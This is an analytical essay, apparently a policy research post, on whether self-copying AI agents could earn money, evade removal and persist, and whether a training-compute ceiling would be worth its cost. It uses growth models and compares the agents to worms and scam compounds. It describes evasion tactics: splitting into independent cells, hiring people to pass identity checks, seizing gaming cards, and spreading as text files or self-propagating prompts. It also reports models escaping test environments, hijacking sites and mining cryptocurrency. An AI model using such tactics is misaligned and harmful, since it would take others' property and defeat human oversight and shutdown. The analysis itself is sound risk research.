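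At Air and colleagues' prices, 160 H100s would cost $400 to $640 an hour, a few hundred times as much as the A100 that ran Qwen3.6-27B. But one installation could serve 300 agents at once if each used 50 tokens a second, which would bring the cost down to $1.30 to $2.10 an hour per agent. A large model's main disadvantage for a replicating agent is therefore the size of the smallest installation. The agent would have to obtain 20 servers before it could run, and losing any one would stop the whole installation until the agent found a replacement.

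But twenty servers may not be very hard to rent. Another participant in the debate had just rented three eight-chip servers without any identity check.

### How far consumer-chip models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It does not appear to have published a newer figure for consumer chips. Small models probably trail the best available models by at least as much as the best open-weight models of any size do. Epoch AI found that those lagged by an average of four months in 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

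Epoch AI warns that the real lag for consumer-chip models may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. If the lag nearly doubled on private benchmarks, as *How far behind are open models?* found for open models in general, it would be about one to two years.

Even a short lag could greatly reduce an agent's ability to work alone. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would reduce a 27-hour horizon to between 2.7 and 8.5 hours. This assumes that small models trail by as much on long practical tasks as on benchmarks, but they may trail by more.

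These small models also give some idea of how much a ceiling would limit capability. In Epoch AI's data, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The best proprietary model at the time, Grok 4, scored 87%. If Alibaba used 36 trillion training tokens, the small model took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it would have been legal under a 10^24 FLOP ceiling. Grok 4 took about 770 times as much.

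In its work on the capabilities index, Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a 770-fold difference in compute is worth

ln(770) / ln(6) ≈ 3.7 years.

But OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% only eight months before the small model appeared, so the small model lagged much less than its training compute would suggest. Tuning for benchmarks may explain part of the difference, and the small model may also have learned from larger ones. A ceiling would prevent new large models from being trained for small ones to learn from, so the capability lost might at first be equivalent to a lag of about eight months, then grow as the existing large models became outdated.

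### Chips outside the large data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google's share, about 5 million H100-equivalents, is roughly a quarter of the total, so the total is about 20 million. Owners other than these five companies have at most 6 million of that.

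These other owners include smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Many of their chips are also in large data centres, so 6 million is an upper limit on the number outside such centres. That figure is becoming outdated, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity to run agents is growing faster, by 4.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

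Gaming cards come on top of this, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its chip counts. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts that 193 million graphics cards for PCs will be in use at the end of 2030. Shipments are shrinking slightly, so the present number is probably similar. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that 5.43% of the gaming computers surveyed in July had 24 GB of graphics memory and 25.9% had 16 GB. Applying these shares to all graphics cards gives

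193 million × 5.43% ≈ 10 million cards with 24 GB

193 million × 25.9% ≈ 50 million cards with 16 GB.

These are rough estimates and probably too high. Gamers tend to buy better cards than other people. HotHardware also suspects that a quirk in the survey inflated the share with 16 GB, because older and cheaper cards are still the most common. Halving both figures would still leave about 30 million cards that could hold a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

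An agent could not use most of these cards, because their owners switch them off, play games on them and might notice heavy use overnight. But if it gained control of one in a thousand, it would have enough hardware for 30,000 copies. An inspection system designed for data centres would not detect any of these copies.

### Whether the loss of capability outweighs the saving

Lowering the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP costs a model about

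ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

of progress at Epoch AI's rate. In return, a dense model needs a tenth of the memory and a tenth of the arithmetic per token. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Without the lower ceiling, an agent could therefore cut its costs tenfold by settling for the performance of the best models from 12 to 17 months earlier. Under it, the same saving comes with a loss of 2.6 years. These averages come from benchmarks rather than replication, but they suggest that the lost capability matters more.

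There is also a simpler reason to expect this. Developers build small models with or without a ceiling, and a higher ceiling allows every small model that a lower one does, as well as larger models that can help train the small ones. An agent looking for a model that needs little hardware would therefore usually have at least as good a choice under the higher ceiling. A lower ceiling would make replicators that need little hardware more dangerous only if it led developers to put much more effort into small models, and the extra effort made up for the lack of larger models to help train them.

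A lower ceiling would delay ARA, but the copies that eventually appeared might be smaller and harder to find. Suppose that ARA takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Under a ceiling at that level, the first capable model might need an eight-chip server. Under a 10^24 ceiling, it would appear about 2.6 years later and might fit on one chip. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about ten times as much computing power would be sold each quarter by then. Defenders would have had more time to prepare, but no practice with larger copies that were easier to find. A treaty that slowed research into better algorithms would lengthen the delay, though chip production could continue in the meantime.

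### Choosing between 10^24 and 10^26

The choice of ceiling depends mainly on C, the smallest amount of training compute that might produce an ARA-capable model. If C is below 10^24, neither ceiling prevents replication, and governments would have to find copies that may run on gaming cards. If C is between 10^24 and 10^26, only the lower ceiling can prevent replication, at least for a time. In that case, it matters little that the copies are smaller, because the legal models cannot yet replicate.

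With the same safety margins as before, 9 for better algorithms and 10 for improvements to finished models, a ceiling of 10^26 would be low enough only if

C ≥ 9 × 10 × 10^26 = 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is 18 times the training compute of Grok 4. A ceiling of 10^24 needs a C of only 9 × 10^25.

The higher ceiling is easier to enforce, and its most capable models might need several data-centre chips, which cloud companies can monitor more easily than home computers. But a training-compute limit doesn't require developers to make their models that large, and they already have commercial reasons to make them smaller. Choosing 10^26 therefore wouldn't ensure that replicating models need data-centre chips.

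## Whether self-copying agents would survive and do serious harm

Suitable chips may be plentiful, but an agent has to pay for or steal them, and then keep them. Segerie thinks a population of copies could become as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus. The critic thinks police and cloud companies would keep it at the fringes of society. Who is right depends largely on whether the copies can multiply faster than people shut them down.

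### A simple growth model

Suppose each copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. It saves the difference until it can pay the s dollars needed to set up another copy. Meanwhile, defenders shut down a share h of all copies each hour. The population then grows each hour by

growth rate = (r − c)/s − h

Take r = 3, c = 2 and s = 100, which are invented values. Each copy saves a dollar an hour and needs 100 hours to pay for a successor. Without any policing, the population grows by 1% an hour and doubles in

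ln(2) / 0.01 ≈ 69 hours.

If defenders remove more than 1% of the copies each hour, the population shrinks and eventually dies out. At exactly 1%, a copy lasts 100 hours on average, or about four days. The population therefore survives only if the average copy lasts longer than it takes to earn enough to pay for a new copy.

The table changes one or two values at a time. It shows new and removed copies as a share of the population.

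| Example | New copies per hour | Removed per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | 1% | None | Doubles in 69 hours |
| Slow policing | 1% | 0.3% | Doubles in 99 hours |
| Fast policing | 1% | 2% | Halves in 69 hours |
| Slow policing, and earnings fall to $2.20 | 0.2% | 0.3% | Halves in 29 days |
| Slow policing, and setup costs $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Halves in 14 days |
| Slow policing, and setup costs $10 | 10% | 0.3% | Doubles in 7 hours |

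A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, Segerie's 2024 post, worries about an agent whose only goal is to clone itself as much as possible. Such an agent would not have to outdo anyone, the commenter argues, as long as it could pay for itself. In the model it needs slightly more than that, because it also has to replace the copies it loses:

r − c > h × s

If policing is slow and setting up a new copy costs $100, the extra amount is only 30 cents an hour, so the commenter is nearly right in such cases.

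### Evidence on earnings, costs and removal

The running cost is the least uncertain of the four terms. Renting the single chip that ran the most successful small model in the Palisade experiment costs up to two dollars an hour.

The setup cost is much less certain. Each replication in that experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts would use at most about $6 of computing time. But an agent that rents its machines also needs accounts, deposits and perhaps a person willing to pass an identity check. Nobody appears to have measured the cost of these, and the outcome in the table depends on whether setup costs $10 or $1,000.

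Online scammers have taken billions of dollars through fake romances, bogus investments and illegal gambling, according to a United Nations report cited by Fortune (2025). A copy earning $3 an hour around the clock would make about $26,000 a year, so each billion dollars of annual revenue could support about 38,000 copies. But agents would have to compete with human scammers for that money, and no experiment has shown an agent earning a steady share of it.

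People are already trying to build agents that fund themselves, by means ranging from prediction markets and gig work to issuing cryptocurrency tokens, according to the 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators*. Many fail and some succeed, though the essay warns that it is very hard to separate results from hype. In the discussion of *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, one commenter's main hope is that profit margins would narrow quickly if everyone started doing this. A modest fall would be enough to shrink the population in the example, which, with slow policing, starts to decline once earnings drop below $2.30 an hour.

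For the removal rate, Air and colleagues cite a report by the security company Mandiant that puts the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. If defenders removed half of the copies within ten days, the hourly rate would be

ln(2) / 240 ≈ 0.3%.

That is the slow policing in the table, which would not stop the population in the example. But Mandiant's figure describes intruders in company networks, many of whom do little until they are ready to act. An agent that keeps an expensive chip busy all day gives the owner more reason to investigate. The owner also loses income whenever somebody else uses a chip that can run a good model.

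Detecting an escaped model is also only the first step in stopping it. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* discusses a case in which someone knows that one is running on Amazon's cloud. The company's staff might agree that it should be shut down, but they might not have the legal right to switch off a server that a customer had paid for. If settling the legal question took a week, the model would have another week to earn money for its successors.

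### Policing many small cells

The critic expected busy agents to be easy to find and shut down. The researcher who estimated the hardware for a 10-terabyte model disagreed, at least about removing them completely. The agents could hire people to obtain chips for them, and there would always be countries with laxer rules and hosting companies that ask few questions. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own approach to security, so that discovering one would not expose the rest. The researcher pointed out that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate even when governments spent heavily on it. Parts of this would be challenging for the agents, but none of it would need superhuman ability.

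Cells weaken the best argument that clean-up would be easy, which is that copies of one model share the same habits. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 200 independent cells, they have only a 13% chance of finding all of them, however many copies each cell contains.

The researcher said rogue agents would not get 5% of the world's AI chips, or enough to rival a large legitimate company, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and sellers handled new chips more carefully. The researcher also said the skills agents need to survive would not be enough to take over, or even to do significant damage. The researcher did not think people should focus on weak agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves.

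A small change to the growth model allows for both views. Suppose the removal rate starts at h(0) when there are few copies and rises in proportion to their number N:

h = h(0) + k × N

The population then levels off where new copies and removals balance, at

N = ((r − c)/s − h(0)) / k

If the rate of new copies stays at 1% and the removal rate still starts at 0.3% but rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 1,000 copies, the population levels off at 7,000. Police attention therefore limits the population's size, as the critic says, but the other researcher is right that the population does not disappear.

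Defenders can eliminate the population only if they keep removing more than 1% of the copies an hour even when few are left. Sustaining that effort is politically awkward because the last copies do the least harm and are the hardest to find. If a crackdown left ten copies and policing then returned to normal, the population would be back to half its old size in about 39 days.

In a 2026 debate about the same question, one participant forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips would be equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. A security consultant in the same debate guessed that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group for more than a few weeks. The consultant mostly sees companies that have just been hacked, and tried to adjust the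 guess for that.

### Worms, botnets and scam compounds

Ordinary malware has survived serious efforts to remove it. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet. In 2021, police from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers about a decade later, although Microsoft had published a patch before the worm appeared. Its makers had apparently abandoned it by then, so it had persisted for years without doing much.

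These programs had advantages that an AI agent lacks. They were small, they ran on almost any computer, and Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it. But most worms, unlike the experimental AI worm, depended on fixed methods. WannaCry disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017 by exploiting a single weakness, according to CleverHans, the website where the AI worm's makers describe their work.

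The AI worm's speed gives a rough growth rate for agents that steal their computing power, which hardly depend on earnings or rent. The worm reached half of a 33-machine network in five days. If it started from one machine, it doubled about every 30 hours, or grew by 2.3% an hour. Defenders would have stopped it if they had removed each copy within 43 hours on average. A well-run security team could probably work that fast, but a company that takes ten days to notice an intruder could not.

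Southeast Asia's scam industry is a better comparison for agents that operate in many small groups and have to earn money to keep running. In January 2026, Cambodia announced a crackdown to eradicate online scams by April. *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authorities raided some operations and many others shut down. In Myanmar, the army announced that it had closed KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, but PBS's *Why Southeast Asia's online scam industry is so hard to shut down* reports that work continued without interruption at other centres.

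Compounds full of forced labourers are much easier to find than rented servers, yet they persist, which suggests that online crime can last even when its location is known. Activists quoted by Fortune attribute this partly to the ringleaders remaining free. Agents would have no ringleader to arrest, but they would also have no allies in local government. Much of the compounds' resilience may come from people, and agents would need human accomplices to get the same protection.

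### The 13,000-copy simulation

Palisade Research also built a public simulator that chains together the copying times and success rates from its experiment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve simulated hours. At that rate, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes, and defenders would have to remove each copy within about 76 minutes on average to stop the growth.

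The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast. Another twelve hours at the same pace would produce about 170 million copies, far more than all the world's AI chips could run. The simulator also relies on results from easy targets, and in the experiment Opus's copies ran on the weaker Qwen. The figure mainly shows that finding suitable machines, rather than copying speed, would limit a real outbreak.

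Two outside experts were fairly calm about the experiment, though both took the trend seriously. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls the agent "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, considers the threat less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords, and worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a more alarmed view that we are quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

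Some of the experts also told Live Science that moving such large files around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that this is a useful signal, but note that companies working with AI move large models all the time. An agent needs machines with powerful chips, which tend to be in places where such transfers look normal. The experts' point is therefore strongest for ordinary offices, which have few machines an agent could use.

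Worrying about criminals instead, as Watkins prefers, does not remove the problem either. A criminal could release a self-copying agent on purpose and then lose control of it or stop caring what it does. People could also keep such agents running for profit. An agent that can pay for its own computers can probably earn a little more than they cost, and its owner could handle the identity checks and keep the profit.

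### Agents that spread without moving weights

An agent can copy itself without copying the model it runs on. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, runs agents that rely on a language model hosted elsewhere. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a set of text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one agent from another. The weights moved in the Palisade experiment were over two million times larger. To reproduce, the agent copies its text files to another server and starts the framework there. The copy has the same personality and instructions, and can use the same model or a different one.

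This needs no AI chip at the new location, and some hosting companies offer small servers for free. The copy still has to pay for the model's answers, unless it uses somebody else's account. It can also mutate easily, since that only takes an edit to a text file. The selection that Segerie fears could therefore begin earlier with these agents than with agents that carry their own weights.

Defenders have more ways to stop them, however. The hosting company can close the server, a bank can block the payments, and the company running the model can refuse their requests. If a population depended on one company's model, that company could stop nearly all of it at once by recognising and refusing its requests. The essay's author later put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20%, excluding scams that people start. One reason was that open-weight models were still poor at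 long tasks, so the agents would depend on a few companies. That protection is weakening, now that the best open-weight model is only about two months behind the proprietary ones on general benchmarks.

Some copies could spread through agents that belong to other people. Air and colleagues report that in 2024 Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a prompt that made AI applications pass it on to others. A contributor to the discussion of *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* thinks such prompts would be harder to catch than rogue agents, because an infected agent keeps doing its normal work and uses few extra resources. The victims pay for the computing, so the growth model's earnings and costs no longer apply. The spread depends instead on how many other agents each infected agent reaches before someone cleans it up.

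A training-compute ceiling would not directly limit either kind of spread, because the text can run on existing models. It could only stop the underlying models from improving. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial services plan their response in advance, because a small population would be much easier to eliminate than one that had begun to evolve.

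### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a "highly isolated" test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and told them to attempt advanced attacks, but the models apparently chose Hugging Face themselves, to get information for their task. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, who sees the incident as a warning not to make models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that the same abilities help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models can help OpenAI raise money.

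In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed. MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026) covers the company's reply. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major escapes by that point, but objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word attributes human motives to software and obscures more important issues.

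An earlier case comes closer to an agent acquiring resources. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money without the need to find customers. But it earns a surplus only if the coins are worth more than the agent's electricity and chips cost, which is easiest if the agent uses computers and electricity that someone else pays for.

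These incidents are good evidence that agents can get past careless containment without being told to, but they show little about whether agents would survive, because the developers still controlled the models and could switch them off. Nobody appears to have reported a population of agents that pays for its own computers and replaces the copies it loses. In October 2026, the commentator Hetzscholdt, in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, still described fully independent replication as unproven.

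### How much harm would justify a ceiling

A population of agents could survive for years and do little damage, as the Conficker worm did, so harm has to be judged separately from survival. The table lists the possibilities from least to most serious, each with a response that might be proportionate.

| Grade of harm | Comparable case | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Spam and ordinary computer viruses | Better filters and account checks |
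| Lasting criminal industry | Scam compounds, which take billions of dollars | Police work and customer checks by cloud companies |
| Major disruption | WannaCry, or NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion | Faster patching and legal powers to close servers quickly |
| Severe harm | OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Limits on releasing weights, and perhaps on training |
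| Loss of control | None | A global ceiling, if it would work |

*Personality Self-Replicators* expects agents that copy only their text files to cause harm mostly in the first two grades. Agents with their own weights could do more harm. Someone building a worm to cause major disruption might not need a frontier model, because hospitals are among the worst-protected organisations, according to the security consultant in the 2026 debate. OODA Loop's *Adaptive, Agentic AI Worms Loom as Next Enterprise Threat* cites NotPetya and earlier worms as examples of what defenders should try to prevent.

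Let B be the yearly cost of a ceiling, including the lost benefits of the models it bans, p the yearly chance of the harm without it, q the share of that chance it removes, and H the size of the harm. The ceiling is worth its cost if

p × q × H > B

Suppose a ceiling costs $500 billion a year, which is an invented figure of less than half a percent of the world's output. A disaster the size of NotPetya every year would not come close to justifying it, even if the ceiling prevented every one. Severe harm costing $500 billion would have to be nearly certain each year. With a 3% yearly chance and a ceiling that removes half of it, the harm would have to exceed

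500 billion / (0.03 × 0.5) ≈ $33 trillion,

or more than a quarter of what the world produces in a year.

If the ceiling removes only a tenth of the chance, the figure rises to about $167 trillion. The reduction could be that small, because a ceiling does not affect open weights that people already have or agents that spread as text. A cheaper ceiling would lower the figure, and so would counting deaths more heavily than money. But with any plausible values, the harm from nuisance and ordinary crime is far too small to justify a ceiling, and the case for one depends on a small chance of something close to a permanent loss of control.

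The step from survival to loss of control is the least supported part of Segerie's argument, because it depends on selection, and how fast selection would work is unknown. The researcher who argued that the agents could survive thought a takeover would need much greater abilities, many more resources or a position inside something like the military. Agents that people cannot remove might also do indirect harm by making a later slowdown harder.

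Small outbreaks might provide some of the missing evidence. Some participants in the 2026 debate expect weak agents to reduce the larger risk by showing governments the danger and giving defenders practice. Others expect people to get used to weak agents, as they did to spam. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed. The dilemma is especially difficult for a ceiling, which has to be in force before anyone trains a capable model, so governments would have to judge the chance of losing control of self-copying agents before seeing even a modest outbreak.
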